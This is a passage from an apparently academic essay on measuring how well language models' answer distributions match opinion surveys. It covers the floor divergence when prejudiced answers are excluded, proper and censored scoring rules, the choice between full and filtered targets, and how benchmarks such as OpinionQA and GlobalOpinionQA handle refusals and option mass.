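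The same choice arises for whole questionnaires. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) uses one model to estimate how often people choose each answer and another to generate complete questionnaires. It then reweights the questionnaires to match the estimated shares while staying as close as possible, by KL(Q‖P), to what the second model produced. In a test on European Social Survey countries that the models had not seen, the JS divergence for combinations of related answers was 0.009, compared with 0.039 when each question was simulated separately. The error on single questions was 0.014 either way.

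A developer could use this kind of reweighting to remove a view. If the only constraint is that nobody gives the excluded answer, the closest set of questionnaires drops everyone who gave it. In the earlier example of a second question, this lowers the yes share from 50 to 44.4 percent. Adding a constraint that keeps the yes share at 50 percent makes each remaining yes respondent count 1.25 times. Huang and colleagues' formula for splitting the remaining error does not apply to a filtered target, because it assumes that no answer has a target share of zero.

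### The floor and the excess divergence

The floor is the lowest divergence from the full target that a model can reach without giving any excluded answer. The excess divergence is what remains after subtracting it:

floor = minimum of D(P, Q) over all allowed Q;

excess divergence = D(P, Q) − floor.

For an f-divergence, the floor is ε f(0) + (1 − ε) f(1/(1 − ε)), so it depends only on the excluded mass ε. For the Wasserstein distance, the floor is the sum, over the excluded answers, of each answer's share times the number of steps to the nearest allowed answer.

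Subtracting the floor makes questions with different excluded shares easier to compare. A model that follows the filtered target exactly has a JS divergence of 0.025 on a question where the developer excludes 5 percent of respondents and 0.108 where the developer excludes 20 percent, but its excess divergence is zero on both. In the running example, the shifted model has an excess JS divergence of 0.005, which comes entirely from its mix of allowed answers.

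With KL(Q‖P), the excess has a simple meaning. For any allowed model,

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_A) − log(1 − ε),

so subtracting the floor leaves exactly the divergence from the filtered target. Both targets then rank allowed models in the same order. JS divergence has no such identity. The shifted model's excess is 0.0054 bits, but its JS divergence from P_A is 0.0057.

The floor applies only to allowed models, and a model that gives excluded answers can score below it. The unfiltered model, which matches the public exactly, has an excess JS divergence of −0.052. A model that gives all four answers equally often scores −0.012, although a quarter of its answers are prejudiced. A low excess is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of the model's answers that are excluded.

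Subtracting the floor also doesn't show whether the developer excluded too much. Suppose a model gives only the first two answers, in the ratio 4 to 3. If the allowed set contains three answers, the model's excess JS divergence is 0.117. If the developer then decides that the third answer is unacceptable too, the excess falls to zero even though the model hasn't changed. The floor rises from 0.052 to 0.169, so a reader who sees both the excess and the floor can detect the change.

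Total variation also doesn't penalize an allowed model for adding the excluded share, ε, to the wrong allowed answers, so it can miss larger errors as ε grows. For example, if the public's shares are 30, 20, 10 and 40 percent and the developer excludes the last answer, the filtered target is 50, 33.3 and 16.7 percent. A model that answers 70, 20 and 10 percent has zero excess total variation, as does a model that matches the filtered target.

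Subtracting the floor doesn't work for KL(P‖Q), because both the score and the floor are infinite. Researchers who use the JS distance also need to state whether they subtract the floor before or after taking the square root. For the shifted model, subtracting before gives 0.073 and subtracting after gives 0.011.

### Scoring part of a distribution

Forecasters have dealt with a closely related problem. A bank, for example, may want to know whether a forecast describes large losses accurately and care little about the rest of the distribution. Forecasters evaluate such forecasts with a scoring rule, which assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. We can apply a scoring rule to a survey by treating the model's distribution as the forecast and each respondent's answer as an outcome. For all the scores below, lower is better.

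A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower average loss than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Many plausible rules are not proper. Suppose the loss for each respondent is 1 − Q(y), where Q(y) is the probability the model gives to that respondent's answer y. In the running example, a model that matches the public has an average loss of 0.70, but a model that always gives the first answer, which is the most popular, has an average loss of only 0.60.

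*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the logarithmic score, −log Q(y), is strictly proper. The average log loss of a model Q exceeds that of the true distribution P by KL(P‖Q).

In 2007 the economists Amisano and Giacomini proposed a weighted log score, which in its simplest form counts the loss only for outcomes in the region of interest. This makes the score improper, because a forecast can get a better score by moving probability into the region, whether or not outcomes fall there that often. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which evaluators score only the occasions when severe weather occurred and forecasters do best by always predicting it.

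With the allowed set as the region, the unfiltered model has a weighted log loss of 1.514 bits and the filtered model 1.377, so the filtered model appears to describe the public better than the public's own distribution does. The difference of 0.137 bits is the same error that comes from omitting the infinite term from KL(P‖Q).

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, introduced two proper alternatives. They explained the idea in an earlier version, *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (2008), by splitting each observation into two stages. An observer first learns whether the outcome lies in the region, and then learns its exact value. The conditional score uses only the second stage, and only for outcomes inside the region. The censored score uses the first stage for every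 outcome and the second for those inside. With δ for the share of excluded answers that the model gives, the two losses are:

- conditional: −log [Q(y) / (1 − δ)] if y is in A, and 0 otherwise;
- censored: −log Q(y) if y is in A, and −log δ otherwise.

The conditional score divides out the total probability the model gives to the answers that weren't excluded, so the model can give excluded answers at any rate below 100 percent without changing its score. The censored score treats all the excluded answers as one category, so it depends on how often the model gives any of them but not on which ones. Statisticians call this censoring because it resembles data in which some values are known only to lie beyond a limit.

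Diks and colleagues tested the scoring rules on 10,000 simulated series, each with 2,000 draws from a normal distribution. They compared the true distribution with one that makes extreme values more likely, scoring only draws below −2.5. The weighted log score almost always ranked the wrong distribution higher. Both new scores ranked the true one higher on average, and the censored score separated the two distributions more clearly.

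The table shows how far the average loss of each of the four invented models from the earlier comparison exceeds, under each of these scores, that of a model that matches the public exactly. The log scores are in bits.

| Score | Filtered | Unfiltered | Shifted | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional log | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Censored log | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0.654 |
| Censored quadratic | 0.014 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.275 |
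| Conditional log plus quadratic term for δ | 0.010 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.203 |

The conditional log score is 1 − ε times the KL divergence between the two renormalised distributions, so the inflated model gets a perfect result on this score too. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast proportional to the truth inside the region reaches the optimum, as Holzmann and Klar (2016) prove in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*.

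The censored log score detects the inflated model's error but gives the filtered and shifted models an infinite loss. It is identical to the ordinary log score in this example because only one answer is excluded, so grouping the excluded answers loses no detail. The two scores differ when the developer excludes several answers. For example, the earlier model that swaps the shares for "agree" (8 percent) and "agree strongly" (2 percent) has an excess censored loss of zero, because the censored score omits the part of the KL split that compares how responses are distributed among the excluded answers.

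Holzmann and Klar also show that adding any strictly proper score for whether the outcome falls in the region makes the conditional score sensitive to the excluded mass. Adding a log score produces the censored log score, while adding a quadratic score contributes (ε − δ)², which stays finite when the model never gives an excluded answer. The last row of the table uses the quadratic version, which ranks the unfiltered model first, then the filtered, shifted and inflated models. Every allowed model incurs the same extra loss of ε², so the floor is ε² and P_A is the only allowed distribution that reaches it. However, the total adds bits to a squared difference, and a developer could change the ranking by rescaling either part.

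de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid this mixture by combining the excluded outcomes into one category before applying a single scoring rule. They prove that the result identifies the right probabilities inside the region whenever the original rule is strictly proper. Their illustration is a vase with one silver, two orange and three blue balls, from which a player wins only by drawing silver. Jim guesses one silver, four orange and one blue, and Pam guesses two, one and three. Pam's KL divergence from the truth is lower, 0.17 bits against 0.46, because she is right about the blue balls. After censoring, only the chance of silver matters, so Jim scores zero and Pam 0.10. The conditional score cannot separate them at all, since a region with one outcome always has a conditional probability of 1.

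Their method also works with the quadratic score, which gives the finite values in the table's third row. But de Punder and colleagues note that KL divergence is the only f-divergence that proper scores generate. Total variation and JS divergence, which many alignment benchmarks use, therefore don't correspond to any proper scoring rule. Researchers can still combine the excluded answers before calculating either measure, because both equal zero only when the two combined distributions match. With these measures, however, they can't score a model one respondent at a time and average the results.

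### Ordered answers

A strictly proper score can still reward a model for softening a view. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is strictly proper, and for survey answers numbered in order it leads to the sum of squared gaps between the model's and the public's cumulative shares. Against the full target, the shifted model scores 0.010 and the filtered model 0.018, where lower is better. A strictly proper score always ranks the public's own distribution first, but it doesn't guarantee any particular order among models that cannot match that distribution.

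*Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) develops a weighted CRPS that remains proper when evaluators emphasise part of the range. On a survey scale, the weights apply to the gaps between neighbouring answers. If a developer drops the gap between the third and fourth answers to concentrate on the allowed answers, the score no longer distinguishes the third from the fourth. The shifted model's score then falls to zero and the filtered model's to 0.008.

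Other distance-based scores have the same difficulty, since a combined category of excluded answers needs a position on the scale. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) studies medical and other data in which observation may end before an event occurs. Its method caps both the forecast and the observed time at the point where observation stopped, which places all later times at that boundary. This works for continuous time because an event has zero probability of falling exactly on the boundary. On a four-point survey scale, the boundary may be an answer that 20 percent of respondents chose, and placing the excluded tenth there merges the two groups. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving a single excluded answer in its original position, but the shifted model then still gets a better full-target CRPS.

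### Which distribution counts as the truth

Whether a score is proper depends on which distribution we call true. If the truth is the full target P, the weighted log score is improper, because the filtered distribution P_A has a lower average loss than P. But the score gives no weight to respondents who chose an excluded answer, and the remaining respondents follow P_A. Its average is therefore 1 − ε times the ordinary log loss against P_A, which makes P_A its unique optimum. So although forecasters rejected this score for misrepresenting the population, it is strictly proper for a developer whose stated target is P_A. We can calculate the best model for either target, but choosing between the targets requires a reason from outside the mathematics.

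## Arguments for scoring against the full survey, the filtered survey or both

The choice of target depends on the score's purpose and on who decides which answers to exclude. In the running example, the fourth answer is assumed to be prejudiced, but in a real survey someone has to judge which answers are.

### Two questions with a disputed boundary

Developers could disagree about which views to remove for two questions in GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset of Durmus and colleagues. One asks whether men, on the whole, make better business executives than women. The other asks whether employers should give priority to people of their own country over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

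*Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023), a United Nations Development Programme report, counts anyone who agrees with the first statement as biased against women. By that definition, 43 percent of the world's people are biased, but the share varies widely by country. The International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry for the United States, *World Values Survey* (2024), shows that 12 percent of respondents agreed in 2017. Its entries for other countries show 42 percent in Czechia in 2022, 44 percent in Malaysia in 2018 and 65 percent in Iraq in 2018. These figures are unweighted, so they only approximate the share in each country as a whole. The OECD, citing the same survey, puts the share in Egypt above 70 percent.

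Opinion on the second question varies just as much. IHSN reports that 44 percent of American respondents favoured priority for nationals in 2017, 33 percent opposed it and 23 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. It reports 74 percent in favour in Russia that year. King's College London's *UK attitudes to immigration among most positive internationally* puts support at 11 percent in Sweden, 27 percent in Germany and 29 percent in the United Kingdom in 2022. Support in Britain had been 65 percent in 2009.

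Whether this second view is a prejudice is disputed. Cooray, Marfouk and Nazir, in *Public opinion and immigration*, analysed the answers of 78,743 people in 53 countries and called the preference for nationals a form of discrimination. Yet many governments write the same preference into their work-permit rules, which require employers to look for a local candidate first. UNDP also counts as biased anyone who agrees that men should have more right to a job than women, a claim with the same structure. A developer who excludes that answer but allows priority for nationals has to explain why citizenship is a fair ground for priority and sex is not. The arguments for that distinction come from law and political philosophy, not from survey results.

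Popularity doesn't settle the matter either. Priority for nationals was clearly reasonable in Britain in 2009 by Sorensen and colleagues' test of wide agreement, and by the same test it may be unreasonable in Sweden now. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for training models on values from international surveys, uses another rule. It keeps beliefs about what people ought to do, because these bear most on how an AI should behave, and drops personal habits and beliefs about how the world is. This removed 18 of 59 question groups. For reasons unrelated to prejudice, such a rule would probably keep the question about employers and drop the one about executives, which is worded as a claim of fact.

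### The case for the full target

The full target P records how respondents answered when they could choose any option, whereas the filtered target P_A is calculated for a hypothetical survey with some options removed.

If a model is meant to describe the public, leaving out prejudice makes the description wrong. Suppose a government wants to test messages that might persuade Iraqis that women can run companies. If nobody in its simulated sample doubts this, the government learns nothing about the 65 percent of Iraqis who do.

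Models already tend to underrepresent socially undesirable views. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which simulated groups matched real opinion closely on many questions but did worst on socially sensitive ones, where the models shifted towards socially desirable answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that the mismatch was largest on subjects such as racial diversity and gender equality, and suggests that training against explicit bias may also suppress the implicit biases that make simulated people realistic. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), which compares simulated opinions with data from the American deliberation project America in One Room, warns that such errors could mislead policy decisions. If the views a model misses are also the ones removed from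 the target, scoring against the filtered survey counts these errors as successes.

Scoring against the filtered survey also creates a conflict of interest, because the developer who chooses the filter also chooses the standard for judging the model. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent, while about 31 percent of both Americans and Russians chose that answer. This looks like a failure to represent a common view. But a developer could rule that answer out after seeing the result. The target would then exclude the view of nearly a third of the public, and the model's omission of it would count as correct.

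Santurkar and colleagues note that the American Trends Panel has had problems with social desirability bias, meaning that some respondents give the answer they think sounds better. P may therefore understate prejudice. That is a reason to improve the survey, but it doesn't favour filtering, which would understate prejudice even more.

The main objection to scoring against the full survey is that it treats intended behaviour as a mistake. A model that never agrees with the statement about executives has a total variation of at least 0.65 from the Iraqi answers and at least 0.12 from the American ones, and it can go below those figures only by starting to agree. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model which represents human opinion perfectly may also replicate human biases. This matters in practice because Jo and others now train models directly on survey distributions. *Improving the Distributional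 Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which fits models to the answers of particular social groups, urges caution about spreading bias and stereotypes.

Supporters of the full target can reply that the penalty is known in advance, so an evaluator can subtract it and compare only models that respect the restriction. The developer can enforce the restriction separately, so that whether the model expresses a prejudice never depends on the score. This works as long as the restriction holds. But if a public leaderboard ranks every model by its distance from P, a developer can still move up by relaxing the restriction.

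### The case for the filtered target

A score should measure how well a system does what its developer intended. Suppose a developer announces that a model will never assert that men make better executives. If the model never does, and otherwise gives each answer in the right proportion, it has met its specification, but a score of 0.65 against the full survey would suggest that it still needs fixing.

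The clearest reason for specifying a target that leaves out some views is that a model matching the public repeats common opinions even when they are harmful. This concern is behind Sorensen and colleagues' window of reasonableness. They add that random variation in a model's answers is undesirable where its behaviour needs tight control, and that matching a population may be unwanted in settings such as customer support. They would also not let users steer a model towards some attributes, such as hate speech, though they admit that any list of acceptable attributes may be subjective or arbitrary.

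Despite their remark about racist views, Santurkar and colleagues used the survey as respondents answered it as their reference. They rejected the assumption that a closer match is always better. In their account, alignment depends on whose opinions the evaluator chooses, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They therefore offered their dataset and measures as probes to help developers understand a model and help users spot groups it misrepresents. They explicitly did not want people to treat them as a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately.

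Sorensen and colleagues disagree with that restriction. They argue that in many cases developers should try to increase a model's pluralism as well as measure it. Anyone who shares that goal but worries about racist views has a good reason to filter them out, because training a model to match an undesirable distribution does harm, even though measuring a model against one can be harmless.

A nearly perfect score can hide a very large omission. The table shows the percentages for each answer to the executives question in two countries, leaving out respondents who gave no answer or said "don't know". The filtered rows exclude both forms of agreement.

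| Target | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full | 2.4 | 9.3 | 50.0 | 38.2 |
| Iraq, full | 39.8 | 25.1 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| United States, filtered | 0 | 0 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Iraq, filtered | 0 | 0 | 64.8 | 35.2 |

The total variation distance between the two countries' answers is 0.53 before filtering and 0.08 after. A developer could copy the allowed American answers, label them Iraqi and come within 0.08 of the filtered target. The result would omit what two-thirds of the Iraqi respondents said and miss most of the difference between the countries.

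A defender of filtering can answer that the developer announced the omission and so deceives nobody who reads the announcement. To prevent abuse, the developer could also fix the filter before testing the model, or let an outside body choose it. UNDP's index, for instance, comes with seven indicators and published cut-offs, but some of the cut-offs are strict. A respondent who rates equal rights for women at 7 out of 10 as an essential feature of democracy counts as biased. Almost 90 percent of people have at least one bias by these definitions, so removing every biased respondent would leave only about a tenth of the public. UNDP designed the index to measure how common bias is, not to decide what a model may say. An outside filter stops developers from tailoring the exclusions to their model's weaknesses, but someone still has to justify the cut-offs.

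### Excluding preferences from social choice

Economists and philosophers discussed a similar problem long before language models existed. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and some theorists in the field argued that certain preferences should not count.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that utilitarians should ignore clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He thought our duty to satisfy other people's preferences rests on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. He still counted the person's other preferences. Deleting one survey answer follows the same principle, but deleting the respondent also removes answers that Harsanyi would have counted.

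Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, defended a broader version in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished filtering outputs, as when a bill of rights blocks a decision however people vote, from filtering inputs, which means disregarding some preferences before adding up the rest. He argued that filtering inputs can be compatible with respect for people, partly because people have some preferences they would rather not have.

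The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare rejected such exclusions. He counted every preference according to its strength and relied on the victims' preferences to outweigh the malicious ones. Another objection is that excluding preferences is circular. If combining preferences is how we find out what is right, we cannot first use a view of what is right to decide which preferences to combine.

Harsanyi's rule is also hard to apply to a survey because it depends on motives. One respondent may favour jobs for nationals out of hostility to immigrants, and another because they think a government's first duty is to its citizens, but both tick the same box. The statement about executives is a belief rather than a preference, and Harsanyi dealt with mistaken beliefs separately, by asking what people would want if they knew the relevant facts.

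More importantly, Harsanyi and Goodin asked which preferences should influence a decision. Someone who ignores malice when dividing a budget can still report accurately how many people are malicious. Harsanyi's and Goodin's arguments therefore support limits on what a model recommends or does, but give no reason to change a description of the public. Goodin's output filter suggests a way to separate the limits from the description, since a bill of rights restricts what a majority can enact without changing the vote count. A developer could likewise keep P as the reference and restrict the model's answers to the allowed set.

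### Using both scores

Wu and Bodhwani ask evaluators to state whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately transforming it. They reason that finding out people's opinions is a separate task from choosing what a system should do about them. A system that estimates public opinion may need survey weights, while a tool for public deliberation may give extra space to neglected arguments. Both designs can be defensible, but the best design for one purpose may not be the best for the other. The distinction between estimating and transforming also applies to a prejudice filter, although the filter lowers the weight of a view and their examples mostly raise the weight of neglected groups.

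The statement helps readers interpret a result. Wu and Bodhwani describe a subgroup that splits 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model has dropped the third answer entirely. That is an error if the developer was estimating opinion and may be intentional if the developer was transforming it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether a model keeps rare but credible answers. This check doesn't settle the disagreement about the boundary, because someone still has to decide which answers are credible.

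Reporting both scores can also rule out some bad models. Sorensen and colleagues propose multi-objective benchmarks, which show every score separately. A model is at the top of such a benchmark if no other model does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. We can apply this to the four invented models from the earlier comparison, using total variation from P and from P_A.

- The unfiltered model scores 0 and 0.10.
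- The filtered model scores 0.10 and 0.
- The shifted model scores 0.10 and 0.078, so the filtered model improves on it.
- The inflated model scores 0.45 and 0.55, so both the filtered and unfiltered models improve on it.

An evaluator can therefore reject the shifted and inflated models without deciding which target is right, but choosing between the other two models, or any compromise between them, requires that decision. For example, a model that gives the fourth answer 4 percent of the time and keeps the others in proportion scores 0.06 against the full survey and 0.04 against the filtered one. If the evaluator uses the Wasserstein distance, the shifted model can't be rejected either, because it is closer to P than the filtered model is.

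Training forces a more definite choice, because an optimiser needs a single number to minimise. Suppose a developer gives the full target a weight of λ and the filtered target the remaining 1 − λ:

loss = λ KL(P‖Q) + (1 − λ) KL(P_A‖Q).

Each KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus a constant, and cross-entropy is linear in the target. The model that minimizes the weighted sum of the two divergences is therefore the weighted average of the two targets, λP + (1 − λ)P_A. With equal weights in the running example, this model gives the four answers 42.2, 31.7, 21.1 and 5 percent of the time. It expresses the prejudice half as often as the public does, which satisfies neither those who want an accurate simulation nor those who want the view removed.

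Under total variation, the best model can be such a compromise only if the weights are exactly equal. Otherwise, the best model is whichever target has more than half the weight, either the full target P or the filtered target P_A. Even a slight difference in the weights the developer chooses therefore determines which target the best model matches.

Readers learn much more about a finished model when the developer states the aim and reports both scores, but the dispute then becomes which score the developer should optimise and which should appear in the headline. A developer who trains towards P_A could keep the distance from P as a probe, as Santurkar and colleagues intended. The developer could also advertise only the filtered score and put the full one in an appendix. Either practice would comply with the request to report an estimate or a transformation.

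### Survey simulators and general assistants

The intended use is often a reason to prefer one target. An analyst using a survey simulator wants to know what a population would answer. Sorensen and colleagues consider distributional pluralism crucial for this kind of work, including simulating populations and testing new questionnaires. The full survey should be the primary target here, because the analyst will otherwise draw false conclusions about the public.

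An accurate simulator of public opinion can still cause harm if someone uses it for another purpose. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* mentions targeted advertising, targeted misinformation and chatbots that imitate different groups of users. Restricting access would address some of these risks without making the simulator less accurate.

A general assistant is different because its answers may influence what users believe. If 65 percent of a sample agree that men make better executives, that is no reason to tell 65 percent of users that it is true. The filtered target is not obviously right for an assistant either, because the assistant would express mild disagreement with the statement to some users and strong disagreement to others, at random, in proportion to the remaining responses.

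*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) presents a method for training models on conflicting preferences. On highly contested issues, it recommends a neutral answer or, if necessary, a refusal, rather than mirroring the population. It also warns that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that apparently neutral wording can hide a bias. On such issues, an Overton-pluralistic answer, which sets out the reasonable positions, may be better than a random draw from either target. The case for the filtered target is stronger when a system needs to produce varied opinions for the public to read, such as sample comments for a discussion site.

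The same assistant may need both targets for different requests. If a user asks whether men make better executives, the developer can reasonably keep the answer within the allowed set. If the user asks what share of Iraqi respondents think so, the right answer is about 65 percent, but an answer based on the filtered target would be zero. An evaluator can score the model's stated percentages against P and its expressed opinions against P_A or some other rule. The evaluator has to test both because Liu and colleagues found that a model's stated percentages often differ from its answers.

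## What existing benchmarks already leave out

Anyone who deliberately filters a survey will probably start from the code and scoring rules of an existing benchmark. The benchmarks in this section all leave something out, such as refusals, replies that aren't on the list of options, or whole questions, though none of them removes answers for being prejudiced. These omissions can change a score in the same way as a deliberate filter. A developer who copies how a benchmark handles them also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether readers can see how much was excluded.

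### Refusals in OpinionQA

In the original OpinionQA study, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 demographic groups, using 1,498 questions from polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. Those models are now of historical interest, but later studies have reused parts of the scoring method.

The questions typically end with the option "Refused". The Wasserstein distance requires a number for every option, and a refusal has no natural place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore dropped refusals from both the human and the model distributions and rescaled the rest.

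When the last option was a hedging answer such as "Neither" or "About the same", they kept it and gave it the average position of the others. For example, "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" become 1, 2 and 1.5. One question, about white people darkening their skin for a Halloween costume, offers both "Not sure" and "Refused". If the hedging rule covers "Not sure", the score places people who are unsure halfway between "always acceptable" and "never acceptable".

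An appendix reports refusals separately. On average, they made up 1.5 percent of human answers, 1.8 percent of answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-001 (the lowest rate among the models) and 21.2 percent from AI21's j1-grande (the highest). Dropping refusals barely changes the human target, but it removes about a fifth of j1-grande's answers. If j1-grande had matched the public exactly whenever it didn't refuse, its alignment score would be a perfect 1, even though the total variation distance between its answers and the public's would be about 0.20 with refusals included.

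The refusal rate also leaves out any refusal that isn't given by choosing the "Refused" option. Santurkar and colleagues divided the probability of the "Refused" letter by the total probability of all the option letters, so a model that is about to write "I'm sorry" instead of a letter doesn't count as refusing. They remark that models trained on human feedback rarely refused in this format, even though developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues.

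A developer could easily train a model to choose "Refused" wherever it would otherwise have given an excluded answer. In the running example, such a model gives the first three answers 40, 30 and 20 percent of the time and refuses the other 10 percent. OpinionQA's rescaling makes its answer distribution identical to that of the filtered model, which never refuses and gives the allowed answers more often instead. Both models therefore get the same main score, though the appendix would show the difference.

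### "Don't know" as an answer in GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Many of these questions, including those about business executives and jobs for immigrants, offer "Don't know" or "DK/Refused" as a lettered option. The score treats this option like any other answer, which it can do because the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance ignores the order of the options. The Wasserstein distance depends on that order, so a benchmark that uses it has to drop "don't know" or assign it an arbitrary position.

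Other items have no option for respondents without an opinion. The question about sex between unmarried adults has four answers, all substantive, and a question about banning headscarves in public places has only "good idea" and "bad idea". Any respondents without an opinion are missing from these targets.

The same benchmark therefore applies two standards to a model that never answers "don't know". Suppose a tenth of respondents give that answer and the model never does, but its other answers are in the right proportions. Its similarity score is 1 if the item doesn't list "don't know" but 0.77 if it does, the same as for a model that omits a prejudice held by a tenth of the public. The average score depends partly on how many items include the option.

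Keeping "don't know" as an answer also means that its share grows when a developer filters the target. Suppose 60 percent of a country's respondents agree with a prejudiced statement, 35 percent disagree and 5 percent don't know. Removing agreement and rescaling gives 87.5 percent who disagree and 12.5 percent who don't know. The "don't know" share has more than doubled, although no respondent's answer changed. A developer who doesn't want this could hold that share at 5 percent and rescale only the remaining opinions, but then the target is no longer the conditional distribution P_A.

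### Training on SubPOP and the World Values Survey

When researchers train a model on survey targets, how they treat non-answers affects both what the model learns and how it scores. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced SubPOP, a set of 3,362 questions for training models to predict how different groups respond. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel, and the 133 test questions come from the General Social Survey.

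They illustrate the training method with a question about the chances that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The question has four substantive answers and a fifth, "Refused". They describe training the model to match the survey's distribution over all five answer letters by minimising KL(P‖Q). A model trained this way would learn to choose "Refused" about as often as the group does.

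In the released test data, however, each record contains a response distribution that sums to one and a separate field for the share of respondents who refused. This suggests that the stored distribution leaves out refusals, as OpinionQA's does. If so, anyone can restore the complete distribution by multiplying each answer's share by one minus the refusal rate. But the illustration and the data would then imply different targets, and anyone who wants to know whether a SubPOP model has learned to refuse would have to check which target the training code uses.

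Cao and colleagues dropped two rare options from the World Values Survey, "not applicable" and "refuse to answer", but don't report what share of respondents chose them. In their sample target, on interest in politics in Andorra, the four answers have 15.16, 29.02, 28.31 and 27.51 percent. These add up to exactly 100, so the target leaves out people who declined to answer or had no opinion. Their description of the data doesn't mention "don't know", although GlobalOpinionQA lists it as an option on a question from the same survey. An answer that is rare overall can still be common on a sensitive question or in one country, which only a figure for each question would show.

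Cao and colleagues also tested their models on the Pew part of GlobalOpinionQA, where "DK/Refused" is often a listed option. They say its format is similar to that of their main dataset, but they don't say whether they kept this option. If they did, their two tests treat people without an opinion differently, which could explain part of any gap between the scores.

### How much probability the listed answers hold

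These benchmarks also ignore every token except the option letters, so a low option mass means that they drop much of the model's output.

In OpinionQA, option mass, the probability a model assigns to the answers being scored, varied between models and was highest for those trained on human feedback. Santurkar and colleagues describe it as typically reasonable, "at least 30% on average", and use it to check that the rescaled distributions are not just noise. A model at 30% still placed about 70% of its probability outside those answers.

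Guo and colleagues apply a stricter standard, calling a median option mass below 0.5 a collapse because more than half of the probability is then on something other than the listed options. In one of their examples, the model should have chosen one of five numbers, but it gave the letter "A" a probability that rounds to 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. A model with a median option mass of 0.3 on OpinionQA would also count as collapsed, though far less severely.

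Option mass uses only the first token of each option, and two options can begin with the same token. Lettering the options usually avoids this, but a researcher who uses their full wording may run into it. For example, "Agree" and "Agree strongly" start with the same word, so if a developer allows the first and excludes the second, the probability of that word cannot show how often the model would give the excluded answer.

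Writing the beginning of the model's reply can raise option mass. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median option mass rose from below one half to above it on all nine models they tested with this prompt. The chance that a forecast ranked a correct reader above an incorrect one also rose, from 49 to 62 percent on average across three Qwen3 models, where guessing would give 50 percent.

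Durmus and colleagues had already used an opening of this kind. Their prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "If had to select one of the options, my answer would be", followed by an open bracket, so that a letter is the natural next token. Cao and colleagues used the same template. It probably makes the option mass high, but it does so by leaving the model little opportunity to decline.

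In one of the longer replies that Durmus and colleagues print, their model answered a question about sex between unmarried adults with "Depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgments. The score counts the chosen option as an opinion and ignores the disclaimer.

This opening may be misleading in the other direction for a model trained to avoid some views. If the model avoids an excluded answer mainly by declining to reply, an opening that makes declining difficult could bring the answer back, and the benchmark would record an opinion that users would rarely see. Rescaling the letters has the same problem, but the researcher can at least report the option mass. With a prepared opening, the researcher would have to ask the question again without it to learn how often the model declines.

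### Letters missing from the model's output

OpenAI's interface gave Santurkar and colleagues probabilities for only 100 tokens, and AI21's for only 10. When an option letter was missing from the list, they estimated its probability with the same kind of capped rule as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. This residual-mass rule assigns the letter either the leftover probability or the probability of the least likely listed token, whichever is smaller. The letter's true probability cannot exceed either value, so the estimate is an upper bound.

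*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* uses this rule to simulate 2,420 demographic subgroups in 59 countries, and compares the rescaled letter probabilities with the World Values Survey using JS divergence. This procedure was highly consistent with one in which the models wrote out their answers in text. The main description of the method doesn't include how much probability fell on tokens other than the option letters.

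An upper bound is a reasonable guess when the interface has only cut off a rare answer. It works less well if the developer has trained the model never to give that answer, because the bound then adds the answer back. How much it adds depends on what else the model might write. Two invented models illustrate this. Neither ever gives the fourth answer in the running example, and both give the other three in the right ratio.

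- The first puts 95 percent of its probability on the three allowed letters, and the twentieth token on its list has 0.01 percent. After the rule and rescaling, the excluded answer has about 0.01 percent.
- The second puts only 30 percent on the allowed letters, and its twentieth token has 0.5 percent. The excluded answer ends up with 1.6 percent.

The JS divergence from the full target is 0.051 bits for the first model and 0.025 bits for the second. The second model scores better only because it is more likely to write something that isn't an answer. The KL(P‖Q) scores are 0.85 and 0.15 bits, and both would be infinite without the rule. If two letters are missing, each may receive all of the leftover probability, so together they can receive twice the probability that remains.

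### Why total variation stopped at 0.5

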